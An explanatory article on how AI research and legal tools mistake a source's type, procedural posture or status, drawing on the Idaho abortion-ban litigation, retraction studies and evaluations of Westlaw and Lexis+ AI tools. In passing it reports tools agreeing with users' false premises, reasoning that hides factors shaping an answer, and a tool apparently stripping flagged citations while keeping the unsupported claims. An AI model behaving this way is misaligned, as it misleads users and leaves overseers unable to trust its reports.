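# How AI systems mistake what kind of document a source is

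## Document type, legal stage and publication status: what an AI system has to recognise

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many questions by looking up documents and summarising them. To do this well, a system has to recognise what kind of document it has found as well as what the document says. It has to distinguish a court order from a lawyer's brief, for example, and a paper that a journal has withdrawn from one that still stands. A system that misses these differences can mislead people even if it copies every word correctly. *Source-type awareness* means recognising such differences and letting them shape what the system reports and how.

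In a lawsuit involving the State of Idaho, a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds only while a case goes on. In January 2024 the US Supreme Court granted Idaho's request for a stay, which suspended the injunction. On June 27, 2024 the Court dismissed the matter as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case up when it did, and vacated the stay, which put the injunction back into force. *Gavel* (2026), a study of how well language models summarise long legal cases, gives this timeline. A chatbot that found only the January order might tell a user that the Supreme Court ruled for Idaho, and quote the line that grants the state's application. The answer would be wrong even though the quotation was accurate, because the stay never settled who was right and lasted less than six months.

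### Type, posture and status

Three properties of a document matter here.

- *Document type*, or genre, is the sort of text something is, such as a court opinion, a news report, an opinion column, satire or fiction.
- *Procedural posture* is the stage a legal case had reached when someone wrote the document, together with what the court had to decide at that point.
- *Status* is whether the document still stands and how final it is: preliminary, interim, final, superseded, overruled or retracted.

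Knowing a document's type, legal stage or publication status does not tell you the other two. The January order in the Idaho case can look final because it came from the U.S. Supreme Court, but it ruled on a request for temporary relief, and it was vacated in June 2024.

When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset, the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The resulting opinion may remain good law for decades, but it is not evidence that the events in it took place. Documents outside the law have no legal stage, but their type and publication status still vary separately. A retracted paper is still a research paper, and a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) may be sound.

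A document's type and posture are fixed when it is written, so a careful reader can often work them out from the document alone. Its status can change at any time, as when the Supreme Court's June decision changed the status of the January order without altering its text. A reader could not learn of that change by reading the January order.

### How a system fetches and uses documents

Most systems that answer from documents use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, compares this to an open-book exam. A model asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* can use the retrieved case record instead of relying on what it absorbed in training. The system can lose information about a document's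 type and status at each step, as it searches, splits documents into passages, selects passages and writes the answer.

Search components mostly rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question. Magesh and colleagues point out that relevance in law also depends on time and jurisdiction, which similar wording does not capture. An order and the later order that vacated it concern the same parties and use much the same vocabulary, so text similarity does little to distinguish the one still in force.

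A result from Anthropic's *Web search tool*, which supplies web pages to the company's Claude models, includes the page's address, title and content, and the date of the site's last update. When developers supply their own documents instead, Anthropic requires a source, a title and the text. Neither list has a field for the document's type or status, though a developer could write them into the title or the text.

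Engineers usually split the documents in a collection in advance, into short passages called chunks. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, a 2026 overview, gives two good reasons for this. A single numerical representation of a long document blurs its details, and models given very long texts tend to miss material in the middle. The overview also calls for fitting the chunks to the kind of question. Once split, however, each chunk enters the index without the rest of its document.

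In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often a retrieval system takes passages from the wrong document. Their standard system, which split documents into chunks of 500 characters (roughly 80 words), did so for more than 95% of the passages it retrieved from a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements. This is an extreme case, because non-disclosure agreements are nearly identical to one another. Still, a chunk separated from its document also loses the heading that would identify it as part of a draft or an interim order.

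Reuter and colleagues reduced the problem by putting a summary of about 150 characters at the front of every chunk. They asked the summarising model for the main entities, the core purpose and the key legal topics. They did not ask for posture or status, so a summary would include those only by chance.

Next the system selects a few passages to give the model. This can leave out caveats, because authors often put them somewhere other than the sentence that best answers the question. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model read a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covered one model and one publisher, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool also let Claude write and run code that filters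 results before they enter its context, the text it has available when it answers. A filter that keeps only paragraphs matching the question could discard a correction notice at the top of the page.

Finally, the model can introduce an error when it writes its answer. Even if it has received all the relevant information, it may shorten "preliminarily enjoined" to "blocked" or drop "the plaintiff alleges that" from a sentence.

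### Where the information lies

Whether a model can see a document's type or status depends on where someone recorded it.

A document's status is easiest to recognise when the passage itself states it. Some journals put the word "RETRACTED" at the start of a withdrawn paper's title. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) accidentally included three such papers in its test collection. Three models each read the full texts, and together they identified the retraction in eight of the nine attempts.

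The information may instead be elsewhere in the same document. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that editors often note a retraction only in an article's reference list and leave the main text unchanged. Court judgments pose a similar problem because they commonly recount lower courts' decisions before giving their own ruling. *Vichara* (2026), a system for predicting and explaining Indian appeal judgments, filters out the lower courts' decisions before it summarises the outcome, so that the model doesn't confuse them with the present court's ruling. A model receives this information only if the system also passes along the right part of the document.

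A label or database record attached to a document may also show what type it is. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to machines, has separate labels for reportage, opinion, satire and advertising, though *Describing News content with Schema.org* lists them as "pending". Google's guide for site owners, *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data*, names only the three general types in its title, so a publisher who follows it has no prompt to label satire. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) argues that publishers' labelling practices determine whether retrieval systems can respond to retractions at all.

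Labels are stored outside the text, so the model receives them only if software copies them into its context. Software can also use labels without passing them to the model. For example, the retrieval systems in *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) store a year and a citation with each legal passage, and can limit a search to the manual for the right year.

Information that exists only in a later document is the hardest to recognise. The European Union corrects errors in its laws through notices called corrigenda, which leave the original publication unchanged. The French text of one directive originally required employers to keep certain records for at least one year. The corrected text requires at least two years, but nothing in the original sentence looks wrong.

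Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 officially corrected passages side by side and asked which one applies. The models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance, and naming the law made no difference. When each version carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the corrigendum, the figure rose to 93%, and to 99–100% for the four larger models. Gracia acknowledges that the labels nearly gave away the answer. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement instrument used in the study, though answers of "A" or "B" leave little room for interpretation. The result suggests that, for this kind of error, the larger models mostly lacked information about each version's date and status, and had little trouble using it when it was provided.

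A model can read a later document only if the system finds and supplies it. Otherwise the model has to rely on its training.

### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* occurs when a system fails to report a status that matters, such as a retraction. A *false alarm* occurs when it describes a sound document as retracted, fake or otherwise defective.

Thelwall measured both missed retractions and false alarms, using three openly available models with no internet access. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They often explained, correctly, that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, but a paper's retraction status has to be checked elsewhere. False alarms were rare. On titles and abstracts of sound papers, the models made 28 false claims of retraction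 and gave 48,803 correct answers.

The low false-alarm rate does not by itself show that the models can recognise retracted papers. A program that always answered "not retracted" would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss every retraction, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate need to be read together. The reliability of a retraction warning also depends on how common retracted papers are. If one paper in a thousand had been retracted, then at roughly the rates Thelwall found, about three in four of the models' warnings would be about papers that had not been retracted, because there are so many more of them.

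### Failing to recognise, to apply and to disclose

A miss can come about in different ways, and they call for different repairs.

A *failure to recognise* occurs when the system does not identify what it has been given. For example, it reads the stay in the January order in the Idaho case as a decision on who was right. Sometimes the model lacks the skill, and even software built for the job can perform poorly. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sorts news into objective reporting, opinion and satire. Its classifier scores only 49 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure (macro F1), averaged over nine languages. In other cases, the information never reached the model, as with the unlabelled EU passages, and a more skilful model would probably do no better.

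In a *failure to apply*, the model gives the right answer when asked about the source directly, then disregards it when answering the actual question. For example, it can explain that a stay is temporary and still report the stay as a victory for Idaho. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap with document types. They gave models a single untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, that contained the answer to a factual question, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources and to admit when they didn't know the answer. Every model used the bad source more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all of them could identify the better sources when asked. Those models are now more than a year old.

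Newer models differ widely in whether they act on what they recognise about a source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two conflicting sources, one with a better track record, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on which source it sided with. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable source every time and always switched sides. The test concerned reliability, not document type, and its scenarios had no single correct answer, but it shows that recognising a feature of a source and acting on it are separate abilities.

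A model can express doubt about a source and still rely on it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, planted impossibly precise statistics in one of four conflicting estimates. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the numbers suspicious in its reasoning but still moved its estimate most of the way towards them.

In a *failure to disclose*, the system takes a document's status into account but does not tell the reader. It might notice that the Supreme Court vacated the January stay, disregard the stay and report only that the injunction is in force. That answer is correct, but a reader who remembers news of the stay cannot tell whether the system considered it or never found it.

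Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with document status. The nearest evidence concerns the reasoning that models write out before answering. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews studies in which this reasoning left out factors that affected the answer, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that a hint planted in a question can influence the reasoning, and through it the answer, without the reasoning ever mentioning the hint. It is an open question whether final answers leave out a source's status in the same way.

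### Invented sources and false quotations

Mistaking a document's type, legal stage or publication status is different from the better-known problem of AI systems making sources up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, counts fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented sources separately. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers relied on ChatGPT for legal research, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The database also has a category for outdated advice, which includes reliance on repealed law.

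Errors about type and status belong with the misrepresented and outdated sources. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" if it supports a key claim with a source that it misinterprets or that does not apply. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A reader can detect an invented case by looking up the citation, and a false quotation by comparing the texts. The hypothetical answer about Idaho would pass both checks. To catch the mistake, a reader would have to open the order, understand what a stay is, and find a second order that the answer never cited.

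## Legal research tools that reported a party's argument as the court's ruling

The wrong answer about Idaho would come from misjudging what stage a case had reached. A system can also misread a single, final court opinion, because most sentences in an opinion do not state what the court decided.

### The parts of a court opinion

A judge usually opens an opinion with the facts of the dispute and the history of the case, including any lower court's ruling. The judge then sets out each side's arguments, discusses earlier cases and explains which arguments succeed. The *holding* is what the court decided, as distinct from the facts, arguments and earlier rulings that the opinion recounts. When several judges hear a case, those who disagree with the result can write a dissent, which appears with the majority's opinion but is not part of the court's decision.

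In the United States, lower courts must follow the holdings of the courts above them, but no court has to follow a losing argument or a ruling that a higher court has reversed. The difference can be hard to see on the page. A judge may spend two pages on the defendant's case and reject it in one line. The words "the defendant contends" may appear once and apply to the next three paragraphs. If a retrieval system has split the opinion into chunks, the model may receive the last of those paragraphs with nothing to show that it is the defendant's argument and not the court's view.

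*Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California appeal, concerned a covenant (a binding promise about the use of a property) that barred anyone from running a grocery store in a building. The trial court found the covenant unenforceable, and the appeal court reversed that finding. The opinion contains both courts' conclusions, but only the appeal court's is the holding. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's AI research tool in 2024, it cited *Doo* for the trial court's conclusion.

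### How the 2024 test worked

The study tested three commercial products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the questions to GPT-4, which had to answer without searching any documents.

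The researchers asked the tools 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation materials, and 70 depended on time or place, such as questions about overturned cases. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before the evaluation, so that they could not later keep only the ones the tools answered wrongly. They finished most of the testing by April 22 and tested the Westlaw tool from May 23 to 27.

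Three graders scored the answers by hand, with one grader per answer. A fourth, who had seen only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and gave the same grade 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study's headline figures depend on a broader definition of hallucination than the everyday one. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but misgrounded, meaning that its sources did not support it. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, to support that claim is misgrounded. The researchers counted refusals, and correct answers with no citations, as incomplete.

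By this measure Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and was accurate 65% of the time, while the Westlaw tool hallucinated in 33% and was accurate 42% of the time. The Westlaw tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include a false statement. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in just over one answer in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a law librarian's survey of such studies.

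### What caused the errors

Each product lists the documents it retrieved, but not the exact passages its model received. Magesh and colleagues compared those lists with the answers to work out likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 1.

| Contributing cause (share of each tool's hallucinated answers) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
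|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval: the tool did not find the most relevant sources | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Inapplicable authority: the source came from the wrong place or court, concerned the wrong statute, or had been overruled | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Reasoning error: the tool had relevant text and misread it | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy: the tool went along with a user's mistaken premise | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

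Lexis+ AI failed most often at the search stage, while the Westlaw tool failed most often after finding something useful. Inapplicable authority affected roughly 6% to 8% of all answers from each tool, calculated by multiplying its share of each tool's hallucinations by that tool's hallucination rate. The share was larger for Lexis+ AI because it hallucinated less overall.

None of the four categories is specific to the mistake of crediting a court with someone else's words. The researchers call it a recurring difficulty and give examples, but they do not count how often it occurred.

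### Four misread opinions

*Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) concerned Second Life, an online virtual world run by the defendant, Linden. The judge wrote that "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection" for what they made there. The Westlaw tool used nearly the same words but answered that the court had recognised this protection, even though the passage it cited named Linden as the one making the announcement. A user who believed the answer might cite *Bragg* against some other company as a court's view of who owns virtual goods.

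In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* (2023), the defendant argued that a federal statute on supervised release, the period of monitoring after prison, was unconstitutional. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument, but the Westlaw tool reported that the court had recognised the statute as unconstitutional.

The tool may have mistaken the losing argument for the holding. It may also have been confused by *Haymond*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision that found one application of one subsection of the statute unconstitutional. The Tenth Circuit discussed *Haymond* and explained why that decision did not settle the case before it. Magesh and colleagues give both explanations in different parts of their paper, and the tool's answer alone cannot show which is right.

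Lexis+ AI made a different kind of mistake with *Byrd v. State* (2023). It told its user that a new Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd*. The Missouri Supreme Court described that law in its opinion but then struck it down, which the answer did not mention. The tool had presented the opinion's background as current law. It made a similar mistake with *Arturo D.*, a California case that allowed certain vehicle searches without a warrant. Lexis+ AI presented the rule as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it.

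In the last example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI which standard applies to abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Its citation linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and which no court had overturned. LexisNexis's *citator*, a service that records how later courts have treated a decision, showed a positive symbol next to *Reynolds*. A user who checked the status of the cited case would have been reassured, even though the test came from an overruled case. The researchers ran this question as a trial before they built their test set, so it does not count towards the 17%.

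Ask Practical Law AI also gave the *Casey* test as current law, although all three articles it cited discuss the reversal and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

### Overruled cases that left no citation

Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, red-flags cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. The Westlaw tool never cited a red-flagged case in the answers the researchers graded, but it made many uncited statements based on overruled or reversed cases.

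One answer concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court that is hearing one kind of claim settle related claims too. The tool stated the rule correctly and cited a source, but then added an exception without a citation. The wording of the exception appeared only in the search results below the answer, in a 2003 Missouri Court of Appeals decision that the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on this point in 2004.

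Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations in a second pass, leaving out any case with a red flag. This is conjecture, because Thomson Reuters has published little about how the product works. If they are right, the software used the red flag to remove the citation but left the claim in place. That would be worse than simply failing to disclose the flag, because readers would lose the easiest way to check the claims most likely to be false.

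### The vendors' replies and the study's limits

The first version of the study, in spring 2024, left out the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. The company replied, in a statement carried by infoDOCKET, that this product was not intended for research into primary law (cases and statutes). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also objected that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", when the claim was about the Westlaw tool, which they had not tested. Both complaints were fair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

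In reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, suggested that the study had used kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask. He also said that the product warns users about inaccuracies, and that they can usually spot a wrong answer quickly by using the references and KeyCite. Checking this way works for *Doo v. Packwood*, where opening the case reveals the problem, but it helps less when the tool has left out the citation.

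LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, but gave no figure. Its reply, which Legal Dive printed in full, also defended the promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by explaining that "linked" means a user can open the source by clicking a hyperlink. The citations to *Byrd* and *Reynolds* both meet that standard. The company said an upgrade released in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI by then and accept that their results do not cover the newer version. Neither company's reply included test questions or answers that an outsider could check.

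Dahn's objection to the choice of questions largely agrees with the researchers' own account of their study's limits. The researchers chose hard questions to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and they do not present 17% or 33% as the rate a lawyer would see in daily work. Only the companies know what customers typically ask. The study also used only 202 questions and covered a short period in which the products were already changing.

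A lawyer's final work may also contain fewer errors than the tool's answers. LLRX describes a randomised trial from late 2024 in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with different tools. Those who used Vincent AI, a commercial product that retrieves legal sources, produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students who used no AI.

### United States v. Farris

Lawyers do not always check what these tools produce, as the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows. John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug case. The trial judge increased his recommended sentence because of his leadership role, and Farris appealed this enhancement. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and then filed it. The judges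 became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

In the brief, Howe told the court that it had reversed role enhancements on similar facts and cited *United States v. Washington* (2013), but the court had upheld the enhancement in that case. Howe also cited *United States v. Anthony* (2002) as a case with no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded being a director and supervisor, and the court threw out the enhancement only because of how the trial judge had counted participants. The brief also contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources it cited.

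The *Washington* error resembles the one in *Winter Rose Old Rock* because both times the AI-generated text reported the outcome the losing defendant had wanted. But the court did not examine how the software produced the text. CoCounsel may have misread *Washington*, or it may have written the sentence without drawing on the case. The invented quotations make the second possibility hard to rule out.

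Howe admitted the errors and took responsibility for them. The judges held that citing real rather than fictitious authorities "does not absolve him", and they cited the study by Magesh and colleagues when warning that tools from trusted providers can also produce inaccuracies. They refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. The court said its opinion "does not resolve the underlying merits of Farris's appeal", and a system summarising the opinion should include that statement.

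*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 19, 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, a broad category that includes mistaking a party's argument for the court's ruling. The database covers only errors that courts noticed, and it includes general chatbots as well as legal products, so it cannot give an error rate for any tool. A few of the matters involve specialist legal products. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided on October 2, 2026, the person who drafted several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, quotes one public defender's complaint that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed.

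### Evaluations since 2025

Newer tests of legal research tools have produced mixed results, partly because they measure different things. The most favourable is Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025. It compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without generative AI. The test used about 200 questions from law firms, and the answers were collected in July 2025. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialist products 78% to 81%. On sources, the specialist products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT.

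The Vals AI benchmark is good evidence that AI tools can compete with lawyers on ordinary research questions. It provides little evidence about the products that Magesh and colleagues tested, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication. vLex withdrew Vincent AI and told LawNext that the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools (*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). The published results may well make legal AI products look better than they are overall, because they include only products whose makers were content to have the results published.

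The market leaders did much worse on a narrower task. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws to the Westlaw and Lexis+ features that survey the laws of all fifty states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool reported many laws that do not exist. In one case, it cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code as proof that the state could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Lexis+ AI missed most of the existing laws.

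The researchers' own system, STARA, scored 83%, or 92% after they corrected mistakes in the official answer key. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, and they had to shorten the background information for Westlaw's tool, which accepts only 300 characters per question, so the gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. More importantly, the test concerns statutes, which do not contain losing arguments or dissents.

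So neither evaluation shows how often a current product reports a party's argument as a ruling. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review, notes that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change fast, and that the evaluations measure different tasks. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a standard that would catch arguments misreported as rulings. Evaluators would judge whether the cited authority supports each important claim, given the jurisdiction, date, procedural posture and status of the source.

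The closest recent measurement, by Demir, tested models rather than legal research products. It used CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages in which a judge cites an earlier case and summarizes its holding in brackets. The summary is removed, and a model has to pick it out from five similar ones. In October 2026 the best conventional language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose correctly 88.2% of the time. Demir then replaced the correct holding with a wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added the option "none of these". When no listed holding was right, Gemini still picked one in 38% of items, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%.

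These are inexpensive models, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. The task is also easier in one respect than reading a whole opinion, because every option is a holding from some case, not a litigant's argument. Even so, the results suggest one way a brief like Howe's could come about. A lawyer might ask for a case where the court reversed an enhancement on similar facts, and if the search finds nothing suitable, the model might offer the nearest match.

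Software can catch some of these errors afterwards. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs, added false case summaries written by language models, and had GPT-5 check the citations with access to legal databases. It caught 83.2% of the citations that misrepresented what a real case held. Its overall detection rate was 84.4%, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that more than half of its warnings were about sound citations.

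Demir tried a cheaper check, accepting Gemini's choice of holding only when a second, specialised model made the same choice. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person for review even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

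## Interim orders, appeals and overruled precedents

A system can identify a court's holding correctly and still mislead its user if the ruling was temporary or a higher or later court has since overturned it. Magesh and colleagues found overruled cases in the answers of legal research tools.

### What each kind of ruling settles

- A *preliminary injunction* settles how the parties must behave while a lawsuit goes on, but not who wins.
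- A *stay* only suspends an order or a proceeding, so a stayed order takes effect again if the stay ends. To *vacate* an order, by contrast, is to cancel it.
- A *remand* sends a case back to a lower court, usually after an appeals court has found a mistake. The lower court must follow the appeals court on the point it decided, but may still reach the same result for other reasons.
- A *dismissal* ends a lawsuit or an appeal. After a dismissal *without prejudice*, the plaintiff may bring the same claim again. After a dismissal *with prejudice*, the plaintiff may not. If a court dismisses an appeal, the lower court's ruling normally stands.
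- *Overruling* happens when a court declares that an earlier decision, in a different case, is no longer binding precedent. It changes the law for later cases but normally leaves the old result alone. A *reversal* changes the result of the same case on appeal.

Preliminary injunctions and stays are *interim* rulings, which last only until a further decision. A *final judgment* ends the case in the court that issues it, although the losing side can usually appeal.

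### The Idaho lawsuit from 2022 to 2025

Idaho's abortion ban was due to take effect on August 25, 2022. It made performing an abortion a felony. A doctor could avoid conviction by proving that the abortion was necessary to prevent the patient's death, but preventing serious harm was not a defence. A federal law, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, requires hospitals that take Medicare funds to stabilise emergency patients, which sometimes means performing an abortion. The US government sued on August 2, arguing that federal law overrides the ban in such cases.

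In *The United States v. State of Idaho* (2022), the US District Court for the District of Idaho granted a preliminary injunction, for which the government had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Early in the opinion the judge asks whether Idaho's abortion ban conflicts with federal law and answers, "It does." In the next sentence the judge concludes only that the government "will likely succeed on the merits", but "It does" looks like a final ruling when read alone. The injunction covered only emergency care that federal law required, and was to last until the court entered judgment.

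The table follows the case to its end. A later *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) from the same court confirms the dates of the complaint and the injunction. The other dates come from *Gavel*, whose notes on the case draw on an expert's summary. One of those notes wrongly dates the Supreme Court's stay to November 2023, two days after Idaho applied for it, but two others give the correct date.

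| Date | What happened | A sentence that was correct that day |
|---|---|---|
| August 24, 2022 | The district court granted the preliminary injunction | "A judge has temporarily barred Idaho from enforcing its ban against emergency abortions that federal law requires." |
| September 28, 2023 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stayed the injunction | "An appeals court has suspended the injunction while it considers the appeal." |
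| October 10, 2023 | The Ninth Circuit agreed to reconsider with a larger panel of judges and vacated its stay | "The injunction is back in force while the appeal continues." |
| January 5, 2024 | The Supreme Court stayed the injunction and took up the case | "The Supreme Court has suspended the injunction but has not decided who is right." |
| June 27, 2024 | The Supreme Court dismissed its own review and vacated its stay | "The injunction is back in force, and the Supreme Court has left the main question open." |
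| March 5, 2025 | The two sides agreed to dismiss the lawsuit without prejudice, which dissolved the injunction | "The injunction no longer exists, and this lawsuit ended without a final ruling on whether federal law overrides the ban." |

A chatbot that retrieves only the August 2022 order might tell its user that Idaho may not enforce the ban in these emergencies. Until March 2025, that answer would have been right on about four days in five, since the two stays lasted 186 days in total, but it has been out of date ever since. A chatbot that retrieves only the January 2024 order would correctly tell a user today that the injunction does not bind Idaho, but it would give the wrong reason and suggest that the Supreme Court still has the case.

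The word "dismissed" can also mislead, because the June 2024 dismissal revived the injunction and the March 2025 dismissal ended it. A summary containing only "the case was dismissed" could refer to either.

A search may also return a filing that is not an order. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists 44 major filings in the case, and the injunction, which came 22 days after the complaint, was already document number 95 on the court's docket. The docket on Clearinghouse, a website that publishes civil rights cases, shows that the government attached a "Proposed Order" to its request for the injunction. Lawyers often draft the order they hope a judge will sign, and the draft looks much like a court order but has no legal force.

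Briefs can resemble rulings too. The State of Idaho's *Motion to stay lower court action* (2023) says, "A stay will not cause irreparable injury to the United States." A court granting the stay could have written the same sentence, so only the rest of the document shows that it is an argument.

News and advocacy pages go out of date in the same way as orders. *Idaho v. United States*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, opens by saying that the Ninth Circuit "is considering" the dispute, but the court dismissed the appeals on March 13, 2025. The page also places *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion decision, "two years ago", which suggests the text dates from about 2024. A model could work this out, but only if it had the date of *Dobbs* and added two years to it.

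### Gavel: summarising a whole case

A system can avoid the single-order problem by reading every document in the case, but it then has to pick out the events that matter. *Gavel* measured how well 12 models from 2025 did this by having each one summarise 100 cases from Clearinghouse, 83 of them filed in 2025. The cases ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, the units in which models process text, each roughly three-quarters of an English word.

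The scoring uses a checklist of 26 items, including the filing date, the judge's name, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. A language model looks for each item in the summary under test and in an expert's summary of the same case, then compares the two. An item with a single value, such as the filing date, scores 1 if the values are equal, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 otherwise. An item with several values, such as a list of rulings, gets an F1 score, which falls when the summary leaves out values that the expert included (low recall) or adds values that the expert did not (low precision).

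Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best checklist score, 59.1 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 55.3, GPT-5 scored 54.7, and the weakest model scored 45.8. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because when several people filled in the checklist from the same summary, their agreement was only 83.6 on the same scale.

The models did well on simple facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name. The five best models scored about 0.4 to 0.5 on court rulings and on decrees (here, court orders such as injunctions). They scored below 0.2 on settlements, though only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms to report.

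In a second experiment, models had to fill in the checklist directly from the documents of 40 cases, without a summary. GPT-4.1 read all the documents at once. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a small open model, worked as an agent, searching the documents and reading the parts it chose.

| Checklist item | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 30B-A3B as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Court rulings | 0.62 | 0.50 |
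| Remedy each side asked for | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Appeals and their outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Dates of decrees, including stays and endings | 0.42 | 0.39 |
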